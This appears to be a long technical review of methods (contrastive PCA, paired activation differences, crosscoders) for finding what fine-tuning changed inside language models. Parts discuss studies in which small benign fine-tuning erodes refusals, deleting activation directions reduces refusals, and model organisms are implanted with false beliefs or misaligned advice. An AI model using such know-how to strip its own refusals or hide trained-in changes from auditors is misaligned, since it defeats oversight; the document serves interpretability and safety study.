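*Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two shared factors, z₁ and z₂, and one salient factor, s. The example rotates the point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by the angle s. The shared factors follow a round normal distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. In the background s is 0, so the point doesn't move. An autoencoder that uses the rotated pair as its shared code therefore fits both datasets exactly as well as one that uses the original pair, even though its shared code depends on s.

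They also prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. The true and learned decoders must both be continuous, piecewise affine (made of flat pieces joined at the edges) and injective, so that different factors always produce different data. The learned model must also match both distributions exactly and have the right number of factors of each kind. Each learned code is then a linear transformation of the corresponding true factors and contains nothing from the other kind. The result covers data with normally distributed noise, and Lopez and colleagues extend it to two common kinds of noise in count data. It guarantees that the model separates shared factors from salient ones, but not that it recovers the individual factors within each group.

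A decoder of the required form is easy to build, because networks made of ReLU units, whose output is a straight line with one bend, are piecewise affine. It's less clear that the true decoder, which maps hidden factors to activations, has this form. Language models typically use smooth functions and normalisation steps, so the true decoder probably isn't piecewise affine. A piecewise affine approximation with many small pieces might be close enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

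The number of factors matters more in practice, since nobody knows it in advance. Lopez and colleagues simulated data with five shared and five salient factors, then fitted models with more than five salient factors. They scored how well the codes matched the right factors, with 1 for a perfect split.

| Salient factors in the fitted model | Standard training | Training that balances the two datasets |
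|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Most of the error came from true shared factors leaking into the salient code. This gives a developer false alarms, because structure that existed before fine-tuning looks like something the model learned from it. Penalizing dependence between the codes raised the ten-factor score from 0.66 to 0.76 at a good strength, but a penalty four times as strong lowered it to 0.32. Lopez and colleagues instead set a limit on the dependence and let training adjust the penalty's strength to meet it, which gave 0.77.

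The same simulations included an ordinary variational autoencoder whose codes were divided into shared and salient parts using contrastive PCA. With the correct total number of factors, this method scored 0.74 under one kind of noise and 0.39 under another. Adding contrastive PCA to an existing autoencoder was less reliable than training on both datasets together, though it is easy to do.

Extra factors cause far fewer problems in linear models. Lopez and colleagues prove that if the true and learned decoders are both linear and the fit is exact, extra factors don't make the model mix shared and salient factors. Allowing several salient factors is therefore reasonable in a linear cLVM but risky in a contrastive autoencoder. The proof doesn't cover models with too few factors or models fitted to a small sample.

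Even a linear method that correctly separates salient from shared factors determines the salient ones only up to a rotation, so a researcher who names each one may be naming an arbitrary blend. Contrastive independent component analysis may help. *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* notes that it uses higher-order statistics as well as covariances and has strong identifiability guarantees without assuming normally distributed data.

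### Results that depend on the settings

Nearly every remedy above adds a setting, such as k, ε or the strength of a penalty. In their 2025 review, Hawke and colleagues identify this as a recurring weakness of the field. Papers that introduce a method typically show that it beats earlier ones for some choice of settings, but rarely explain the choice. They often advise users only to try a grid of values, and some give no advice. Two people analysing similar data can therefore reach different conclusions, without being able to tell whether the pattern came from the data or from the settings.

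According to the review, even choosing the number of dimensions to keep remains an open problem for linear methods, because the choice depends on estimates that vary with the estimation method. Most methods also give no measure of uncertainty. cLVMs and PCPCA are partial exceptions, according to the review, while the deep-learning methods in particular lack calibrated estimates.

Plots that change with α can still support the same conclusion. When Tu and colleagues reran the mouse experiment, the plots varied considerably, but cPCA separated the two groups at every α they tried. A conclusion that holds across a wide range of settings deserves more trust than one that appears at a single value. The review suggests using this kind of stability to choose the settings.

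If a researcher tries eight values of α and keeps the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, the separation will look better than it is unless they measure it again on new prompts.

### A checklist for activations

Every check needs a benchmark for what chance alone produces. In neuroscience, for example, *The Geometry of Layer 2/3 Cortical Sound Processing in Slow Wave Sleep* measured how much of the activity that sounds evoke fits within the main dimensions of spontaneous activity. It used half of the spontaneous recordings to define those dimensions and the other half to estimate the highest overlap to expect, since even two samples of the same kind of activity don't match perfectly.

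The equivalent here is to compare the base model with itself. The researcher splits the prompts into two random halves, runs the base model on both and treats one half as the target. Anything cPCA finds comes from the choice of prompts. The researcher then replaces the base model's activations on the target half with the fine-tuned model's and sees how much the top score rises.

This benchmark is too strict when both models read the same prompts, because pairing cancels much of the sampling error. The researcher can instead centre each model's activations, then swap the two models' activations for each prompt with probability one half. Repeating this many times and recomputing the top score each time gives the range of scores to expect when the model labels are arbitrary. With enough prompts, almost any update will pass this test, since two different networks rarely behave identically. The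 held-out variances measure how large the difference is.

A practical sequence would be:

1. Count prompts rather than tokens, and keep all the tokens from one prompt in the same half of any split.
2. Reduce the data to far fewer dimensions than there are prompts, then repeat with more dimensions in case the change was faint.
3. Run the comparison in both directions, and record the mean shift separately.
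4. Choose α and the number of components on one set of prompts, and measure the target and background variances on another.
5. Compare the top scores with base-against-base scores at the same settings, or with the coin-flip version if the prompts are paired.
6. Repeat the analysis on resampled prompts and at neighbouring values of α, and check that the components stay within a small angle of one another.
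7. Don't treat a right angle to known features as a sign of novelty. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* uses random subspaces as a control for this reason. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically come within about one degree of a right angle.
8. With a contrastive autoencoder, test whether a classifier can recognise the fine-tuned model from the shared code, and refit with fewer salient factors to see whether the supposed discovery survives.

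## What has contrastive PCA found when applied to language models?

An arXiv search found only one study that runs cPCA on fine-tuned language models with their base versions as the background. Lee and colleagues found directions that separate harmful requests from benign ones in chatbots trained to refuse. The separation holds on new prompts, but the study doesn't show that the training created it. Deleting cPCA's direction usually had little effect on refusals. A few other projects from 2026 use cPCA or a closely related method within a single model.

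### A search for fragile refusals

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests can stop refusing them after a little further training, even on harmless examples. Lee and colleagues wanted to predict which models are vulnerable to this from their activations alone. They used 21 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and ran different tests on different subsets. They tested four models most thoroughly, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from a different model family.

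They contrasted each aligned model's last-token activations with those of its base version at every layer, using 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts and α = 100. The harmful prompts came from three collections used in safety testing, and the benign ones from two collections of ordinary instructions. In the earlier three-direction example, contrastive PCA with α = 100 finds C, the faint direction that the base model hardly used.

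cPCA doesn't see the labels when it computes a direction, but a gap between the two groups adds variance that it can pick up. If the groups' averages are three standard deviations apart, the gap accounts for 69% of the variance along that direction.

### The separation holds on new prompts

Lee and colleagues measured separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. They fitted cPCA's direction on half the prompts, measured d on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. The table also gives the direction's overlap with a known refusal direction, measured as the absolute cosine averaged over layers.

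| Model | Held-out d (95% interval) | Overlap with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23 (2.96 to 3.51) | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.97 (2.68 to 3.24) | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.71 (2.50 to 2.95) | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 (2.56 to 3.12) | 0.33 |

If both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, a single cut-off sorts about 91% of prompts correctly at a d of 2.71 and about 95% at 3.23. Across 14 models, d was on average only 0.07 lower on the held-out half than on the half used for fitting, and the lowest held-out value was 1.69. Sampling noise alone would not produce this. (One figure is puzzling. Llama's held-out d is higher than either value given for the full data, 2.45 and 2.74, so the team may have computed them differently.)

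cPCA also did better than ordinary PCA here. Simple classifiers reached accuracies of 90% to 96% with cPCA, against 81% to 91% with PCA.

A direction can pass the held-out test without being related to safety. Mistral's separation peaked at layer 1, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the format of the prompts. Its held-out d is still nearly as high as Gemma's, because a formatting quirk carries over to new prompts from the same collections.

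These four models read the prompts without a chat template, so the last token was whatever word or punctuation mark ended the prompt. If prompts in one collection tend to end with a full stop and those in another don't, that alone will make the activations differ. Lee and colleagues partly address this by testing eight models with a chat template, which normally ends every prompt with the same marker. The peak d in these eight ranged from 2.5 to 7.0, so final punctuation can't be the whole explanation, although differences in topic or phrasing still could be.

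Lee and colleagues also tested whether the choice of token mattered, using five models. The peak d was at most 0.27 at the first token, 2.8 to 7.4 at the last token, and 2.0 to 4.6 with averaging over all tokens. They conclude that the signal concentrates at the marker where the assistant's turn begins. The weak result at the first token adds little to that conclusion, because activations in these models can't reflect later words, and with a chat template the first token is usually the same for every prompt.

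### How close is it to the known refusal direction?

The refusal direction in the table is the difference of means described earlier. An overlap of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84°, and 0.33 to 71°. Both overlaps are larger than two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have, but cPCA's first component is clearly not the refusal direction.

For the eight models with chat templates, Lee and colleagues also measured the smallest angle between the refusal direction and the subspace spanned by the top five cPCA components at the peak layer. The angle was below 20° in five models, and the largest was 77°. It was 9° for Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has the lowest overlap in the table. The two measurements differ in prompt format, number of components and choice of layers, so one can't tell which of these explains the different results. It is safer to keep several components when repeating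 the analysis, since the first may miss a direction that the first five contain.

Models may also have other refusal directions that cPCA could find. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions, each from a different kind of refusal. Removing a single safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests on some test sets, but left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in place for certain requests that models decline for non-safety reasons. All the prompts that Lee and colleagues labelled harmful raise safety concerns, so such additional directions probably explain little of the low overlap.

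### Removing the direction

A direction can separate two kinds of prompt without influencing what the model does. To test for influence, Lee and colleagues deleted one direction at a time from the activations at the peak layer while the model wrote its answers, and counted refusals. Four of the six models they tried refused neither too rarely nor too often for a drop to be visible and meaningful.

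In each of those four, deleting at least one of the candidate directions clearly reduced refusals, and deleting a random direction never did. But the effective direction differed from model to model, and it was seldom cPCA's:

| Deleted direction | Models with a clear drop in refusals, out of four |
|---|---|
| First cPCA component | 1 |
| First PCA component | 2 |
| Difference of means | 3 |
| Random direction | 0 |

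The cPCA component worked in only one model, where the other two directions also worked. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a few directions at these layers affect refusal, but most of that evidence comes from directions that simpler methods found.

The large α may explain this. It makes cPCA favor directions along which the base model's activations hardly vary, and the aligned model's activations may vary little along them too. Cohen's d can still be high for such a direction because it divides the gap between groups by the spread within each group, so a tiny gap gives a high value if the spread is even smaller. Deleting the direction removes very little from the activations.

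The earlier example of a feature that turns by 10° during fine-tuning fits this pattern. The overlap between cPCA's component and the feature would be about 0.17, within the range measured for the refusal direction, and deleting the component would barely weaken the feature. The results are therefore consistent with alignment having slightly rotated an existing feature, but they don't prove that it did.

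### The fragility score

Lee and colleagues summarize these measurements in one number per model, the Geometric Fragility Score. At each layer, they multiply the separation d along cPCA's direction by a weight that grows with depth and by one minus the overlap with the refusal direction, then sum the products over all layers. A model scores high if it strongly separates harmful from benign prompts in late layers, along directions that overlap little with the known refusal direction.

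Scores for 16 models ranged from 0.16 to 2.33. The top four were the models aligned only with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Lee and colleagues treat this ordering as a hypothesis because only four models were trained this way.

To test whether the score predicts anything, they fine-tuned seven models on 5 to 200 harmless examples using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 200 examples, six models complied with all 50 harmful test prompts. Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score (1.32; the next lowest was 1.47), complied with 68% on average over three runs. The highest scorer, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, also fits the pattern, because it was the only one of the five models that had refused almost everything at the start to give way after just five examples.

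This is weak evidence that the score can predict robustness. If the two were unrelated, the one exception would still have had the lowest score one time in seven. "Retaining refusal" also oversimplifies Gemma's behaviour. After 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, it complied with every harmful prompt, like nearly all the other models, and it began refusing some again only at 200.

Three of the 16 scored models rank below Gemma, one of them far below, and none was among the seven that the team fine-tuned. Fine-tuning these three would be an easy next experiment. If they refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning and the score works, they should retain their refusals at least as well as Gemma did.

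### Did alignment create the direction?

Lee and colleagues don't report whether the base models also separate the prompts, so their study doesn't establish that alignment training added the separation. Base models are trained on plenty of text about both crime and cooking, so it would be surprising if their activations did not distinguish a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe. Separating the prompts also isn't the same as refusing. According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), earlier work by Zheng and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness independently of whether they refuse.

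A fair version of the missing control would find the base model's own best separating direction on half the prompts and measure d on the other half. If the base model's d were also about 3, alignment would at most have moved or reused an existing distinction. Projecting the base model's activations onto the aligned model's cPCA direction would bias the comparison against the base model on the prompts used for fitting, because α = 100 selects directions along which the base model's activations barely vary.

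The held-out results only partly address the earlier concern about having fewer prompts than coordinates. They show that the aligned model separates new prompts along the chosen direction, but not how much the base model varies along it on those prompts. Reporting both models' held-out variances would show whether the direction is new.

The search also used labels more than the formula suggests. Lee and colleagues used them to choose α and to pick the peak layer, which was the one with the largest separation. For some of the reported peaks, they also took the best of up to ten components. These choices are reasonable for a study of refusal, but a developer looking for an unknown change has no such labels, so the study gives little evidence about whether cPCA would have found refusal without them. A useful rerun would hide the labels, set α by the stability of the components, and ask someone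 to use the top prompts on each component to work out what had changed.

### Contrasts inside one model

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use a cPCA-like calculation to clean up steering vectors. Their target is one model's activations on text that expresses a chosen concept, and their background is the same model's activations on text for the dataset's other concepts. They keep the top eigenvectors of the difference between the two covariance matrices and project the concept's average displacement onto them. This should remove features that the concept's examples happen to share with the other text, such as a topic or a style.

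To test this, they built two training sets for each of ten concepts. One had a natural mix of topics, and the other introduced a confound by drawing about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. Skewing the topics lowered the unprojected vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept, relevance and fluency. The projected vector scored 0.543 on the skewed set, 88% of its score on the natural mix. Using the topic labels to remove the topic direction directly gave 0.583. The projection reduced the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071.

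This is the clearest demonstration so far that subtracting a background can remove unwanted structure from a language model's activations, because the researchers knew what they had planted. The method beat six other steering techniques in all 12 combinations of model and task, but its weight on the background needed tuning. On the general benchmark AxBench, Llama scored 0.61 with the weight fixed at 1 and 0.75 when Xenos and colleagues tuned it for each concept, using 32 eigenvectors both times. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.97.

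The way Xenos and colleagues centre their data might help developers who have several fine-tuned copies of one base model. Ordinary cPCA misses a constant shift, but they centre everything on the average of all the class means, so a class's displacement counts towards its score. This gains nothing with only a base model and a fine-tuned model, because the two sit at equal distances on either side of the midpoint and their displacements cancel when the background has a weight of 1. If there are five datasets of activations and only the target has shifted, by a distance a, the shift adds a²(0.64 − 0.04r) to the target's score along that direction, where r is the weight on the background. At r = 1 that is 0.6a², so most of the shift still counts towards the score.

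Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compare cPCA with the ratio method. They reword a sentence in ways that keep its meaning and in ways that change it, and record how far each rewording moves the model's activation. The rewordings that change the meaning are the target, and the paraphrases are the background. Their method divides the target variance by the background variance plus a small constant. The cPCA baseline instead subtracts α times the background variance from the target variance, but the paper doesn't state the value of α.

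They then used the resulting directions to identify which model a set of activations came from. Averaged over four models, the accuracies were:

| Activations from | PCA | cPCA | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.1% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 84.0% | 87.5% | 94.2% |

A separate test on Llama measured how much of the average difference between two topics fell outside the directions each method found. At layer 16, the share was 97% for PCA, 1.5% for cPCA and 0.5% for the ratio method. Using a background of paraphrases clearly helps, and it accounts for most of the gain over PCA in this test. It is less clear that dividing by the background, as the ratio method does, beats subtracting it, as cPCA does, because a badly chosen α could explain cPCA's worse result.

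The small number of sentences is also a concern. Dasgupta and colleagues describe fitting a separate set of directions around each starting sentence, using ten paraphrases and ten versions with a changed meaning. A covariance matrix from ten differences has a rank of at most ten, yet they usually keep 32 directions. If that description is accurate, at least 22 of the 32 have a ratio of zero and are arbitrary.

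The second row of the table relates to fine-tuning only indirectly. The team found the directions in the original models and reused them unchanged on copies fine-tuned on about 52,000 instructions. Accuracy dropped by only one or two percentage points, so the directions were still mostly useful. This result shows what fine-tuning preserved, since the method never contrasts a fine-tuned model with its original.

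A more distantly related method analyzes attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens by matching one token's "query" with another's "key". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) computes how queries and keys vary together when a hidden property of the two tokens matches, then subtracts the same quantity for cases where it doesn't match. Other properties stay fixed, so the difference isolates the part of the interaction due to that property. The researcher has to name the property beforehand, so the method is a tool for explaining known features.

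### Choosing directions before fine-tuning

Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, use a contrast to decide where fine-tuning should change a model, rather than to find what it changed. The aim is for the model to learn a new task without forgetting old knowledge. Both datasets are activations from the pretrained model. The target activations come from running it on the new task's training data, and the background activations come from running it on text that a pretrained model has generated, which stands in for the original training data.

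In a layer with weights W and inputs x, a small change ΔW alters the output on old text by roughly ΔW x, before the nonlinearity. If ΔW has the form uvᵀ, it adds the vector u to the output in proportion to vᵀx, which is how far the input lies along v. Such an update therefore does little damage if old text rarely produces inputs along v, and it does a lot for the new task if the task's inputs are large along v. The best v has the highest ratio of task inputs to old-text inputs along it. Finding it is the same generalised eigenvalue problem that the ratio methods solve, except that Kim and colleagues don't subtract the means. During training, they shrink updates along directions with a low ratio.

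They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three kinds of task and compared the results with plain LoRA. "Old knowledge" is the average score on three sets of factual questions. The original model scored 25.1.

| Training task | Old knowledge: LoRA | Old knowledge: ratio method | New task: LoRA | New task: ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.7 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Code | 23.6 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 22.2 |
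| Following instructions | 18.9 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

The method also had a better combined score than the five other techniques tested. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer and smaller model, plain LoRA caused much less forgetting, and the ratio method's gains were smaller. The average score across nine abilities the model had before fine-tuning was 35.5 for the original model, 34.6 with LoRA and 36.5 with the ratio method.

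These results show that contrasting two covariance matrices can identify directions that matter for training, which is a harder test than producing a clear plot. They don't show that the same calculation can recover a change after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues choose v, which determines the inputs that trigger a change, while training determines u, the direction in which the output moves. Running cPCA on the layer's outputs after fine-tuning would be an attempt to find u.

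## Do direct before-and-after differences work better?

A researcher can study the paired differences between the two models' activations instead of comparing two covariance matrices. This requires no contrast parameter. When models have been fine-tuned on one narrow subject, the average difference often reveals that subject, which cPCA would probably miss. There is much less evidence for broad fine-tuning, and a conspicuous change inside a model isn't always the one that altered its behaviour.

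### The mean difference and PCA of paired differences

The simplest summary is the mean difference, which is the paired difference δ averaged over many tokens. It shows how far fine-tuning moved the activations overall, and in which direction. PCA of paired differences describes how the change varies from one token to the next. The researcher subtracts the mean difference from every δ, computes the covariance matrix C_δ, and takes its top eigenvectors. (Without the subtraction, a large mean difference will usually dominate the first component.)

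The mean difference is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the base model's, so a researcher could estimate it from two unrelated sets of text. Running both models on the same text makes the estimate far more precise. Suppose activations along some direction have a standard deviation of 10 in both models, and the two models' values on the same token have a correlation of 0.99. With 100 independent samples of text for each model, the mean difference has a standard error of about 1.4. If both models read the same 100 samples, the standard error falls to about 0.14. Matching that with separate texts would take 10,000 samples per model.

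PCA of differences needs paired activations, because C_δ depends on how the before and after activations are matched, but it avoids the cross terms that distort cPCA's subtraction. In the earlier example, a strong old feature was stretched by 5%, and cPCA at α = 1 ranked that stretch above a new feature with a variance of 5. The stretch contributes only 0.25 to C_δ, so PCA of differences ranks the new feature first.

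### Cats, cakes and secret words

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested the mean difference on 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have given a known, unusual property in order to study it. They built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning was of four kinds:

- Twenty models learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad tips for baking cakes.
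- Six trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave more generally.
- Six learned a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word.
- One trained on sequences of numbers that made it love cats.

The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They then averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five token positions.

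The researchers mainly used a technique called Patchscope to turn a mean difference into words. They gave the model a prompt of several tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, and replaced the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of the mean difference. The tokens the model predicted next suggest what that vector represents. For the cat model, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, according to a language model that graded them.

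They also used the mean difference as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday prompts. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

Someone who knows what a model was fine-tuned for can easily read too much into such outputs, so the team gave the outputs to an agent based on GPT-5 that did not know and had to work it out. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly meant that the agent had identified the broad subject and higher grades required details. For comparison, other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Some agents could also send prompts to both models.

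| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mean differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With mean differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a much harder test than separating two known groups on a plot, because nobody told the agent what to look for. But the advantage wasn't universal, since agents without mean differences did very well on the guessing-game models, where asking about the game readily produced an explanation.

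For five of the false facts, on two models, the team also subtracted the version from before chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well. The signal persisted, and the agents' grades did not change significantly. This is useful for finding the last narrow subject a model trained on, but it also means that a strong, narrow shift can hide everything else that changed.

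### Why cPCA would miss this signal

cPCA discards the mean difference between the two models at any one token position, because it is a constant shift. At the start of a text, that shift may be the only difference to find. Many models begin every text with the same marker, so each model's first activation is the same for every text. Both covariance matrices at that position are then zero, however much the two models differ there. Chat templates can extend the problem to more tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5's template opens every prompt with the same system message, so reading the first 11 tokens of 20 prompts would yield 20 copies of the same result.

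Pooling the positions helps a little, because differences between positions then count as variance. The researchers first saw the effect in a PCA of differences on unrelated text, where a single direction dominated, mainly because the difference at the first token was enormous. But in one Qwen model, the mean differences at later positions were much more similar, and centring removes whatever they share.

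### What happens with broader training

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by always making cake-related words more likely, whatever the text. To test this on three models, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the mean difference with the base model's component. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, so the shift had been worsening their predictions there.

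Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the signal, as expected under this explanation. One ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The models still learned the false facts, but less thoroughly. The signal weakened most in Llama 3.2 1B, where even the smallest amount of ordinary text reduced it to the baseline.

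Ordinary chat training leaves little or no such trace. The team compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training and found no clear trace, apart from seven Chinese phrases at one position in one model. In three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on biomedical, food or satellite images, the trace was faint, but the agent could sometimes still work out the subject from it.

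A commercial update is probably more like chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about cake. An average over random web text mostly shows what a model does regardless of the text, so it would be poor at finding flattery that appears only when users share their own writing. Averaging over prompts in which users share their writing should work better, but the developer would have to suspect the problem first.

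Results on some model organisms may not even generalise to others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how easy a model organism is to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained.

Turning vectors into words adds its own errors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes differences in whole sentences and tests this on models that each have a particular word to find. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models with a different word, so the high score on the "book" model was partly accidental. A researcher can check for this by generating descriptions for several unrelated fine-tuned models and ignoring words that appear in all of them.

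### The main directions of drift

The mean difference leaves out how the change varies between tokens. Chopra studied this variation in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, using copies of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy was trained on 50 examples and the others on 2,000 each.

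As we saw, the raw activations stayed close to the originals, while their sparse-autoencoder features diverged much further. The lowest feature similarity, 0.557, was for logical inference at layer 22. At the same layer it was about 0.71 for mathematics and refusal, and 0.873 for tool calling. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for logical inference, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

Chopra takes this as evidence that meaning changed substantially even though the raw activations stayed similar. That may be right, but the two similarities aren't directly comparable, because the raw one includes the shared mean, while the autoencoder first subtracts a fixed offset. The autoencoder also sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. One could test how much this matters by moving the original activations in random directions,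 by the same distance that fine-tuning moved them, and measuring how much the features change.

PCA of the centred differences gave a clearer pattern. The table shows how much of their variance the leading direction explained.

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 17.7% |

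Chopra concludes that fine-tuning makes a broad, simple change in early layers and a more complicated one later. But huge differences at the first token, like those Minder and colleagues saw, could also make the early change look simple. Suppose the differences on 1% of tokens are a distance of 50 from the rest, all in the same direction, and the differences on the other tokens have a total variance of 8. That 1% adds a variance of almost 25, so its direction accounts for about three quarters of the total. Chopra pooled all token positions, so repeating the analysis without the first token of each text would help to test this explanation.

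To interpret the directions, Chopra moved the original activations along each one and recorded which autoencoder features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features by subject. Features related to computer code formed the largest group at layer 22 for both mathematics and logical inference, although neither task involves programming. This suggests that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, but the code groups contained only five features for mathematics and four for logical inference.

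Chopra also argues that refusal training is unusual because it disturbs early layers most, with 30 features switching at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis lists the ten most affected features for each direction it flags as an outlier, so these totals only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Refusal training also changed layer 7 less than either of the other tasks with 2,000 examples, as measured by the cosine similarity of raw activations.

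### Did the change cause the behaviour?

A difference can be large and easy to interpret without causing the model's new behavior. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment, translation and question answering. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns had changed. They then estimated how much the correct answer depended on each connection in the fine-tuned network, using a gradient-based approximation of the effect of corrupting that connection.

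The layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient. To check the importance scores, they corrupted the 400 top-ranked connections, which reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

The result is a good reason not to infer a change's importance from its size, but it doesn't show that the changes were irrelevant. Li and colleagues measured what the fine-tuned model needs to do the task, which includes much that the original model could already do. A layer that recognises words may be essential before and after fine-tuning without changing. Explaining the improvement requires an experiment that transfers the change itself.

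In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June, with gaps of up to 95 months. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. The model represents numbers partly as positions on circles (one circle, for example, tracks the last digit). These circles became visibly neater after fine-tuning, which seemed a natural explanation for the improvement.

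When the team copied the fine-tuned model's values into the original along only the 14 dimensions that hold the circles they had studied, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. But when they copied values along the 16 directions where the two models' activations differed most, they recovered most of the improvement. PCA of paired differences is meant to find directions of this kind, so the result is encouraging for the method, at least on one narrow task.

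The team also trained a copy of the model only to make the circles neater, without rewarding correct answers. It reached 73.3%, but transferring its circles to the original model had almost no effect either. The training had evidently changed other things that mattered more. Someone who found the circles and didn't try transferring them would have had a plausible explanation that fails this test.

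Another approach weights a difference by its likely effect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the mean difference by a matrix that estimates how a shift at one layer carries through to the last, then decodes the result. Suppose the mean difference has length 10 along a direction that later layers shrink to a hundredth, and length 1 along another that they double. The first component dominates the raw difference, but at the last layer the two components have lengths 0.1 and 2. The matrix is only an approximation, because later layers don't respond to large shifts in strict proportion.

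### A placebo for fine-tuning

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) propose ten standards for explaining why a model's behaviour shifted. Two directly address the problems above. An explanation should be specific to the training in question, which requires a placebo, and it should pass a causal test.

A small Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice illustrates the standards. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. The fine-tuned model's rate was 9 to 29 percentage points lower (95% interval). The rate of the placebo, a copy trained the same way on correct medical advice, did not change significantly. The bad advice therefore caused the drop, rather than medical fine-tuning in general.

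The original and fine-tuned models differed most at the third-to-last layer. When Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the original's activations into the fine-tuned model at that layer, the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points. Copying in the other direction lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points, while copying an early layer had no significant effect. These results link the late layers to the behaviour only loosely, because an activation so close to the output already contains most of what the model is about to write. Replacing all of it would probably restore some of the original behaviour in almost any fine-tuned model. Transferring only a few directions, as Todd and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

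The placebo could also serve as the kind of control background suggested earlier. To compare means, the researcher subtracts the placebo's average activation from the badly trained copy's, since the base model's average cancels out. To compare variation around the mean, the researcher could run cPCA with the badly trained copy's paired differences as the target and the placebo's as the background.

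## Do learned feature dictionaries separate shared from new features more reliably?

PCA of paired differences returns a few directions, and each may blend several changes. A crosscoder describes the two models with thousands of features and labels each feature as shared or as specific to one model. This makes it the method in AI research closest in aim to a contrastive latent variable model. Early crosscoders often labelled shared features as new. Training them differently mostly fixes this for chat models, but after narrower fine-tuning, crosscoders trained this way may label no features as new.

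### One encoder, two decoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. For each token, it takes the fine-tuned model's activation x and the base model's activation y on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the equations. The encoder computes one strength for each feature j:

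f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · y + e_j^ft · x + b_j)

Here e_j^base and e_j^ft are learned vectors, b_j is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

- Base: ŷ = Σ f_j d_j^base + c^base
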